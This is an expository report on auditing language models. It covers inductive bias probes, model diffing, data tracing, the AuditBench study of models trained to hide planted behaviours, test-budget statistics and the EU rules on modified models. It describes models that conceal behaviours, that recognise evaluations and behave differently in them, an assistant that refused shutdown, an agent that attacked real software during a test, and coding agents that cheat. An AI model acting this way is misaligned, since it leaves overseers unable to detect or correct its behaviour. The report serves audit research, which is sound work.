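An auditor usually has one finished model and can't build another with a different prior. The auditor can still study how the model extrapolates, compare it with the version before fine-tuning, search its pretraining data, or use an automated investigator to look for hidden behaviour. The auditor can also train the model on random rewards or look for persona directions, as described earlier. These methods mainly address the competence reading, because they can show that a model has a behaviour but seldom how often that behaviour would do harm.

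### The inductive bias probe

One way to measure a prior is to give a model a little data and see how it fills in the rest. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. The probe starts with a hypothesis about the structure a model may have learned.

In a simple case, a piece moves along a line of five squares. It starts on square 1, so the moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on square 2. The hypothesis is that a network trained to predict legal moves keeps track of which square the piece is on. To test this, the researchers gave each square a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled sequences and recorded its answers for new sequences. They did this with 100 such datasets, starting from the same pretrained network each time.

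A network that tracks the square should give the same answer to two sequences that end on the same square, and unrelated answers to sequences that end on different squares. Two scores measure this:

same-state score = Pr[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

different-state score = 1 − Pr[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)].

Here x and x′ are sequences, m is a fine-tuned copy of the network, and φ(x) is the square where x ends. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A network that always answers 1 gets a perfect same-state score but fails on the other score, so the test needs both.

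Every pretrained network predicted legal moves on the five-square line without error, but the pretrained transformer scored 0.48 for same states and 0.68 for different ones. A randomly initialised transformer, fine-tuned on the same small datasets, scored 0.27 and 0.74. Pretraining had moved the network only a little towards tracking the square.

### Orbits without Newton

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They wanted to know whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which a planet's motion follows from its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

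The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with a different simple function of the state as the answer to learn, and fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each. For every pair of new inputs, they measured how similar the copies' answers were:

I(x, x′) = −average over datasets of [m(x) − m(x′)]².

The researchers calculated the same quantity for an ideal model that received the true state and only had to fit the function. If the transformer extrapolated from the state, it would treat the same pairs of orbits as similar as the ideal model did. Instead, it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

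In a further test, the team fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of gravity, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r², then used software to find a formula that matched its predictions. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure produced Newton's law every time when applied to an ideal model given the true state.

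The probe can also suggest what a network has learned instead. In the board game Othello, the pretrained networks tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same legal moves. This is a natural result of training on moves, since predicting a legal move doesn't require telling those boards apart.

A low probe score doesn't prove that pretraining supplied nothing useful. In Othello, pretraining left the transformer's same-state score at about 0.7 and lowered its different-state score from 0.84 to 0.62. But when Vafa and colleagues trained both versions to tell which colour had more pieces, the pretrained one was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the one without pretraining 75.4 per cent. They report that networks with better probe scores adapt better to such tasks. However, they give the correlations without signs, and recalculating the one for this task from their tables gives about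 −0.48. The claim that the probe predicts usefulness depends on that correlation, though the orbital result doesn't.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the orbital failure to the network's design in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were next to each other. They used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs. A transformer given 100 past positions then encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force less well, with an R² of about 0.9. One given only two positions, which are enough for Newton's law but too few to fit an ellipse, encoded the force with an R² of about 0.999.

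The architecture therefore affected which structure the network learned. But Liu, Sanborn and colleagues looked for the force with linear probes, which don't show whether the network would use it in a new task. They did not run the inductive bias probe. All of their planets also orbited the same mass, so the force depended only on position.

The inductive bias probe requires a precise hypothesis and permission to fine-tune many copies of the model. It can show whether the model extrapolates according to that hypothesis, but it would miss any structure that nobody thought to specify. Planets have a known state, whereas testing an assistant's treatment of tenants would require someone to define which tenants' situations count as the same. Vafa and colleagues couldn't fine-tune three commercial models, including OpenAI's o3, so they put ten known force values in a prompt and asked the models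 to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, though the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Model diffing compares two related models, usually the same model before and after fine-tuning. It can compare the text they generate, the scores they assign to possible next tokens, or their internal activity.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares two models' answers to the same prompts. Another model proposes a description of how the answers differ, and a statistical test checks the description on new prompts. In a trial with 36 personas, which the researchers added by instruction, the method identified the persona in every run, using only prompts about other subjects. It needs only the two models' answers, but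 it would miss a change that none of the prompts brings out.

Token scores can reveal changes too slight to appear in the text. In *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), the researchers ran both models on ordinary web pages and calculated, for each possible next token v after a text x,

Δᵥ(x) = ℓᵥ(x; fine-tuned) − ℓᵥ(x; base),

where ℓ is the score before the model converts it into a probability. They then listed the tokens that most often had the largest increases. One test used a version of Llama 3.3 with 52 planted false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, which further training had taught it to hide. The list contained words related to at least a third of them. For example, "chocolate" pointed to a belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them, although an auditor would still have to work out the rule from the word. Some beliefs appeared only with the right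 reference text. Spanish pages brought up words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. The method needs the scores from both models, which must divide text into the same tokens.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference in internal activity between the original and fine-tuned models over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. They translated this average into words and also used it to steer the fine-tuned model's writing. An AI agent given the results identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of 33 models. The best agent without them did so for 39 per cent, even with ten times as many chances to question the models.

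The traces came from training on one narrow subject. When the team mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents could no longer reliably name the subject. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace, so the method works best on models unlike most commercial assistants. Kocher and colleagues' method worked better with mixed data, but it has also been tested mostly on narrow fine-tuning.

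### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison shows what fine-tuning changed, whereas inherited behaviour is what it left alone. The theorem for linear models makes this exact. Fine-tuning gives ŵ = u + P⊥w₀, so the difference from the starting weights is

ŵ − w₀ = u − Pw₀,

where Pw₀ is the part of the starting weights that lies in the space of training inputs. The inherited part, P⊥w₀, has cancelled out. In the earlier worked example, the weights went from (0.5, 0.2, 3) to (1, −1, 3), a difference of (0.5, −1.2, 0). The third weight was responsible for the untested answer of 4, and the comparison gives it as zero.

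An auditor can't find inherited behaviours in real models by looking for the weights that stayed the same, because post-training moves nearly every weight a little. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports that post-training changed all but two of the 339 groups of weights in Qwen2.5-7B. Yet in all eight pairs of models it examined, the layers before and after post-training had a similarity above 0.99, where 1 means identical directions.

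A crosscoder comes closer to listing what remains. It breaks the internal activity of two models into one common set of features, and it can identify both features that stay the same and new ones (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The shared features are candidates for inheritance, but they would include most of what the model knows. Crosscoders can also sort features wrongly. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that standard crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover subtle changes, so a feature that looks inherited may have changed. The opposite error is also possible, because some apparent differences between models can come from how researchers trained the crosscoder (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026).

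Another option is to compare the model with an unrelated one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A behaviour that Llama inherited from pretraining could show up in this comparison, as long as Qwen doesn't share it. Behaviours that both models learned from the web would still not show up.

Auditors can also test the base model. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) had base models repair real software, with support designed for models that can't yet follow instructions well. The base models could already do parts of the work, such as editing and testing code, but post-trained models did them more reliably. This kind of test requires access to the base model, which companies often keep private. It would also miss tendencies like the belief bias in OLMo and T5, which was barely visible before fine-tuning.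 Itzhak and colleagues detected that bias by fine-tuning different base models on the same data, which remains the clearest way to separate inherited behaviour from new.

### Searching the pretraining data

The simplest way to look for the source of an observed behaviour is to search the training data for the same words. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a tool that compares an answer from an OLMo model with all of the model's training data, 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, in about four and a half seconds. The tool can trace phrases and worked calculations to matching documents, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the answer.

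Exact matching also fails when the words change. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables in code broke long matches into short fragments that many documents shared. A threat or a stereotype can take even more forms than code, so word searches are a poor way to trace either.

Counting goes a step further. A model that had memorised its data perfectly would predict the next token v after a text x with probability

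p(v | x) = count(x followed by v) / count(x).

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared this with the predictions of Pythia models. The two matched almost perfectly for 20 per cent of a sample chosen to include both common and rare passages. For those passages, the data alone nearly determine what the model does. But the formula works only if x occurs in the training data. A long conversation about a new situation almost never does, so the method is least useful in such cases, where behaviour is most likely to be unexamined.

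Influence functions can connect texts that share no words. They estimate how much a behaviour would change if the model had trained slightly more on a document z:

influence(z) ≈ −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here f is the log-probability of the behaviour, ℓ(z) is the model's error on the document, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) gives the direction in which the document would shift the weights, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in the behaviour's log-probability.

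In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied this to an assistant that refused to be shut down, saying it enjoyed living and learning. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts only shared words such as "continue" and "existing". The larger model had apparently connected the request with a theme, drawing on text about a frightened human as well as text about an AI. This fits the later finding that assistants pick up traits from stories about people.

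The calculation needs the model's weights and its training data. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the data, so they probably missed more influential texts. They also used the pretrained model, although the assistant that refused had been fine-tuned.

Such estimates need careful checks. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a small model by reinforcement learning, so the training steps responsible were known. Ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, found the responsible steps at more than four times the rate of chance. On two of three runs, this ranking matched or beat the best method designed to find them. A list of the apparent sources of a behaviour may therefore reflect which examples changed the model most in general.

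The decisive check on whether suspected documents caused a behaviour is to remove them and train again. This is practical for fine-tuning data, but for pretraining data it requires a whole new training run. Tracing behaviour to documents can also explain only behaviour that someone has already noticed, and it works less well for habits that come from small contributions by millions of documents.

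### AuditBench

An auditor has to explore a model to find behaviour that nobody has noticed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools for this exploration on models whose secret behaviours were already known. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The team then trained each version not to admit to the behaviour, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models in total.

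An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always use ordinary chat, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
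| Continuing an answer already begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper mattered more than the technique, since the same three techniques did no better than chat alone without it. The agent never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools that inspect internal activity helped with some models, but less than the best prompting tools did. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

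One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. When the target model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on this. The agent then found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the versions with the weaker training against confession.

Success depended heavily on how the team had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These audits need little beyond control over the exact text the model continues. They can find behaviour that no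 one has described in advance, but they miss it when nothing the agent tries triggers it.

### Do planted behaviours resemble inherited ones?

Planted behaviours, like inherited ones, can stay hidden in ordinary use, and the model may not report them when asked. But developers plant them at the end of training, using thousands of examples on one subject. An inherited behaviour may come from weak patterns across a vast amount of text, and it has survived all later post-training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit for this reason, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues give the same warning about narrow fine-tuning in general.

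The models that learned from documents were the easiest to audit, and they look most like a product of pretraining. But those documents all described one behaviour of one named assistant, whereas real pretraining text mentions almost everything, so the result doesn't show that inherited behaviour is easy to find.

Another difference is that AuditBench gives credit only for finding the planted behaviour. Llama 3.3 also has unplanted quirks, some of them presumably from pretraining. These are the kind of behaviour that matters most here, but an agent that discovered a real fault among them would get no credit.

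In a more realistic test, researchers would plant the behaviour in pretraining, put the model through ordinary post-training and withhold the base model from the auditors. Tice and colleagues' models, which differ only in the text about AI in their pretraining data, nearly fit this design. Auditors could receive one of these models without being told which, and try to work out what kind of AI its pretraining data described.

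## Do systems with strong priors need a different audit?

Auditors can search any system for unwanted behaviour, whether it started from a pretrained model or from random weights. But they can run only so many tests, and a system with a strong prior usually has more behaviour to examine. The prior may also make that behaviour easier to understand, which would reduce the number of tests they need.

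### How far a test budget stretches

Suppose a system fails with probability p in a certain mix of situations, and an auditor runs n tests drawn at random from that mix. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can put the failure rate below about 0.1 per cent. But this is an average over the whole mix of situations tested. To get a separate bound for each kind of situation, the auditor has to divide the tests among them.

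| 3,000 tests, no failures | 20 kinds of situation | 200 kinds of situation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of each kind | 150 | 15 |
| Upper bound on each failure rate | 2% | 18% |
| Upper bound if all the bounds must hold at once | 4% | 42% |
| Chance of missing a kind that fails one time in ten | 1 in 7 million | 21% |

The calculation is relevant to the competence reading. Suppose, with invented figures, that a parcel-sorting robot trained from scratch is competent in 20 kinds of situation and a pretrained assistant in 200. The same 3,000 tests would then give much weaker assurance about each kind of situation for the assistant than for the robot. The assistant would need 30,000 tests to match the robot's 2 per cent.

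These bounds treat each kind of situation as a separate problem. If several kinds fail for the same reason, a test of one is also evidence about the others. At the extreme, if all 200 share one failure rate, 3,000 clean tests put it below 0.1 per cent. If they form 20 families, each with its own rate, the bound is 2 per cent, the same as for the robot. But it is hard to know which kinds belong to the same family. Before the blackmail test, an auditor could easily have put chatting and using an email account in one family.

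Auditors can also concentrate tests on the situations where failure would matter most. Giving 2,000 of the 3,000 tests to the ten kinds of situation judged most dangerous lowers the bound for each of those to 1.5 per cent. The other 190 kinds then get about five tests each, which raises the bound for each to about 43 per cent. This allocation is worthwhile only if the auditor has correctly identified the most dangerous kinds.

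A directed search often finds faults faster than random tests, as opponents trained against KataGo did. But the 3/n rule applies only to random samples, so a directed search that finds nothing gives no comparable bound. The rule also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If the auditor misses half of them, each bound doubles.

A system with a weak prior can also have a long list of situations to check. KataGo only plays Go, but Go positions can be sorted into any number of kinds, and nobody had listed the kind that includes the rings of stones.

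### The argument from personas

Marks and colleagues argue that inherited behaviour should be fairly easy to audit with tools that read a model's internal activity. If an assistant's behaviour comes from a character, then dangerous behaviour should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, so auditors know roughly what to look for. The network should also represent these traits much as it did in pretraining, so auditors can use ordinary text about deceitful people to build a detector for deceit in the assistant. And because the network selects one character from many possible ones, that character's traits may be active, and therefore detectable, while the network writes.

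Anthropic already uses such detectors, called probes, for a list of traits in its pre-release audits. A probe for deception that worked across subjects would cover many kinds of situation at once, so auditors would need far fewer tests. There is no similar probe for a Go network trained from scratch, such as KataGo, because no collection of text describes what happens inside the network when it misjudges a ring of stones.

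Some evidence supports the claim about reuse. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model typically work well on the post-trained version too. Marks and colleagues also cite a study in which fewer than 1 per cent of features were specific to the post-trained model. However, such features often concern refusals, false information or the model's emotions, which an auditor would care about.

The figure of 1 per cent may also be too low. Marks and colleagues warn that inherited representations may be easier to interpret with current tools than representations learned in post-training. If the tools detect 90 per cent of inherited features but only 10 per cent of new ones, a measured share of 1 per cent would correspond to a true share of about 8 per cent.

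Personas may also leave some behaviour unexplained. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of Python, as if it were continuing a program. Marks and colleagues think the network had stopped playing the Assistant. Other researchers have found near-meaningless strings of text that make models comply with harmful requests, and Marks and colleagues think these strings exploit faults in how the network plays the character. Probing the Assistant for dishonesty or ambition would not reveal either problem, or the switch between characters in their Olympics example.

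The argument applies much more to what a model tends to do than to what it can do. A probe could detect no malice in a model that is able to break into a hospital's network, and a malicious user could still direct the model to do it. Familiar personas therefore make it easier to audit character, which matters for the harm reading, but auditors still have 200 kinds of ability to test. In AuditBench, tools that read internal activity helped less than the best prompting tools, which is a reason for caution even about auditing character.

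### One base model, many products

When many products share a base model, their developers can also share an audit. Suppose ten companies each run 3,000 tests, divided evenly among the same 200 kinds of situation, and find no failures. Each company gets an upper bound of 18 per cent on the failure rate for each kind. If they ran all 30,000 tests on the base model and found no failures, the bound would be 2 per cent for all of them.

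That bound covers only behaviour that fine-tuning does not change. A fault that the joint audit misses also reaches all ten products, and the companies may check less carefully because they trust the joint audit.

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that has little to do with the training subject. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. A company that tested only the bird names would have missed this. In a more serious case, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that training on chemistry education made a model much more willing to comply with harmful requests.

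Each fine-tuned version therefore needs its own check, though this can be much shorter than the original audit. The company could run the same prompts before and after fine-tuning to see which earlier results still hold. The prompts have to cover subjects far from the new training data.

### What EU rules ask of companies that modify a model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, PYMNTS reports.

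The guidelines use computation as an indicator of whether a change is significant. A change counts as significant if it takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, fixed thresholds apply when whoever modifies the model can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives these thresholds as a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk.

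The European Commission's *General FAQ* expects most fine-tuning to fall below these thresholds, and limits the duties of companies that exceed them to the modification. The test does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a developer's changes to its own model are part of that model's lifecycle and never create a new model.

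This arrangement suits inherited behaviour, because the company that trained the base model is best placed to audit it. It suits the side effects of fine-tuning much less well. When developers train all the weights, computation grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. If the chemistry examples averaged 1,000 tokens each, all 60,000 came to about 0.012 per cent of the 500 billion tokens used to pretrain that model. Reaching a third would have taken nearly 3,000 times as many examples.

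That model was far smaller than the ones the rules are mainly about, but the same proportions could apply to a large one. Because the compute test is only indicative, the Commission might still treat a drastic modification that used little compute as significant. But the FAQ presents the one-third figure as the condition, so a company that relied on it would have little reason to think the provider rules required a new check.

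*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

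### Models that recognise tests

A pretrained model has learned from exam papers, published benchmarks and articles on how researchers evaluate AI, and it can use what it learned to tell a test from ordinary use. A Go program has no such knowledge, although any network might learn to tell a simulator from the real world by small differences in its inputs.

An experiment by Hua and colleagues, described by Marks and colleagues, shows that training on text alone can make a model behave differently when it is tested. Hua's team trained a Llama model on documents stating that it adds type hints, which are optional labels for kinds of data, to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

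In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognises tests. They showed a fresh copy of the model complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. They also checked how often the model's reasoning during the original task mentioned an alignment test.

| Source of the record | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
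|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| A public programming benchmark | 100% | 0% |

The model relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. The gap between the columns shows that a model may not mention a test it is able to recognise. An auditor who reads only the reasoning could miss this ability.

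Newer models raise the question more often. In recent pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs of one test. Both UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) report this figure, which doesn't mean the model concluded each time that it was being evaluated. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are in an evaluation.

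An audit is mainly concerned with whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic looked for such changes using tools that read internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit records, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

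In some experiments, models behave better when they recognise a test. In a quick study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. In an experiment discussed in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

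OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In long tasks where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle, all six models examined made the safe choice less often in tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A wrong description moved its score substantially in the opposite direction from a correct one. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning it would heed in real work.

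A test that the model recognises can therefore give a result that is too good or too bad, and the danger for an auditor is a result that is too good. Suppose a model recognises 95 per cent of 3,000 tests and behaves well in all of them. Only the other 150 show how it acts when it believes a situation is real. Even if it behaves well in those too, the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour in such situations is 2 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. If the 150 tests are spread over 200 kinds of situation, there is less than one test per kind on average.

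In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore measure a model's ability to tell tests from real use alongside its tendency to sabotage safety research. Bad behaviour still counts as evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a test. In replays, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

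### More realistic audits

One way to avoid obvious cues that a model is being tested is to reuse real conversations. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then counted the misbehaviour in the replies. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

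With this method, auditors don't have to think of every kind of situation, because users have already supplied them. Coverage then depends mainly on how many conversations the auditors sample and how well they spot faults. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, the predicted rates of misbehaviour correlated strongly with the actual rates. The method also correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common for 12 of 13 kinds, compared with 7 for predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

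For GPT-5.4, though, the replays were about as accurate overall as assuming that every rate would stay as it had been for the previous model. They were more useful when rates changed by half or more, which is when a developer most needs a warning. They also made one large error, predicting that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, when the real figure was 35.2.

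Replaying old conversations is least effective at finding rare failures and new abilities. A sample of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. Old conversations may also contain few requests that would bring out a new model's latent capabilities, because people had no reason to ask an older model for things it couldn't do.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools, and gave it the original record, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only access to services. A model trying to pick out the real record then mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Without those resources, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

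Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead. The rates they predicted from it were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from the public data are still accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common.

Automated audits can cover requests that users have not yet made. In Petri, an auditing model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools, while another model grades how the target model behaves. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make these scenarios more convincing. The auditing model drafted several versions of each step, and a copy of the target criticised them and chose the one most like real use.

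To measure realism, the team showed each target one audit record and one real record and asked which looked more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit record in 26 per cent of comparisons, up from 10 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 chose it in 7 per cent, up from 2, and GPT-5.5 in 6 per cent, up from 1. A target that couldn't tell the two apart would choose the audit record half the time, so the audits were still easy for the newer models to recognise.

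Realism also changed which faults the audits found. Ordinary audits tended to make the harmful request openly, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the realistic audits, the harm emerged gradually or as part of routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with it, sometimes after identifying the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic, unrequested steps in the realistic audits because the scenarios seldom created the conditions for them. The realistic audits also tended to drift from the behaviour they were meant to test. Spending the same computation on longer audits elicited more bad behaviour but made the scenarios less believable.

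The scores depend heavily on what material the auditing model is given. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to measure how often coding agents cheat, on a scale from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and target, giving the auditor a real codebase lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3. In another, giving the auditor records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the average from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase came from a short description of the benchmark, which probably gave the auditor ideas for tempting the target to cheat.

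A Petri score is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model misbehaves in use. It can still show that a behaviour exists, and it can help compare two models if the auditor and its materials stay the same. Automation makes 30,000 tests feasible, but scenarios from one auditing model may resemble one another, and the 3/n rule applies only to the kinds of scenario the auditing model generates.

### Where to put the effort

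Systems with strong priors and systems trained from scratch need much the same audit methods but different priorities. The auditor should worry most about abilities and habits outside the product's purpose when the system has a strong prior, and more about rare situations within the task when it was trained from scratch. A robot that combines web pretraining with demonstrations should be audited for both.

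| Audit decision | Strong prior | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look first | Subjects and tools that post-training left out | Rare states within the task |
| How to search | Many attempts, varied prompts, and further training to bring out hidden abilities | An opponent or search procedure trained to make the system fail |
| What to compare | The model before and after each fine-tuning, on unrelated subjects too | Several training runs with different random seeds |
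| How to use internal tools | Probe for familiar traits, but don't treat a clean result as proof | Rely mainly on behaviour, since few ready-made concepts apply |
| How to keep tests realistic | Replay real use and check whether the model recognises the test | Check that the simulator matches real conditions |
| What to share | One deep audit of the base model, plus a short check of every version | Successful attacks on similar systems |
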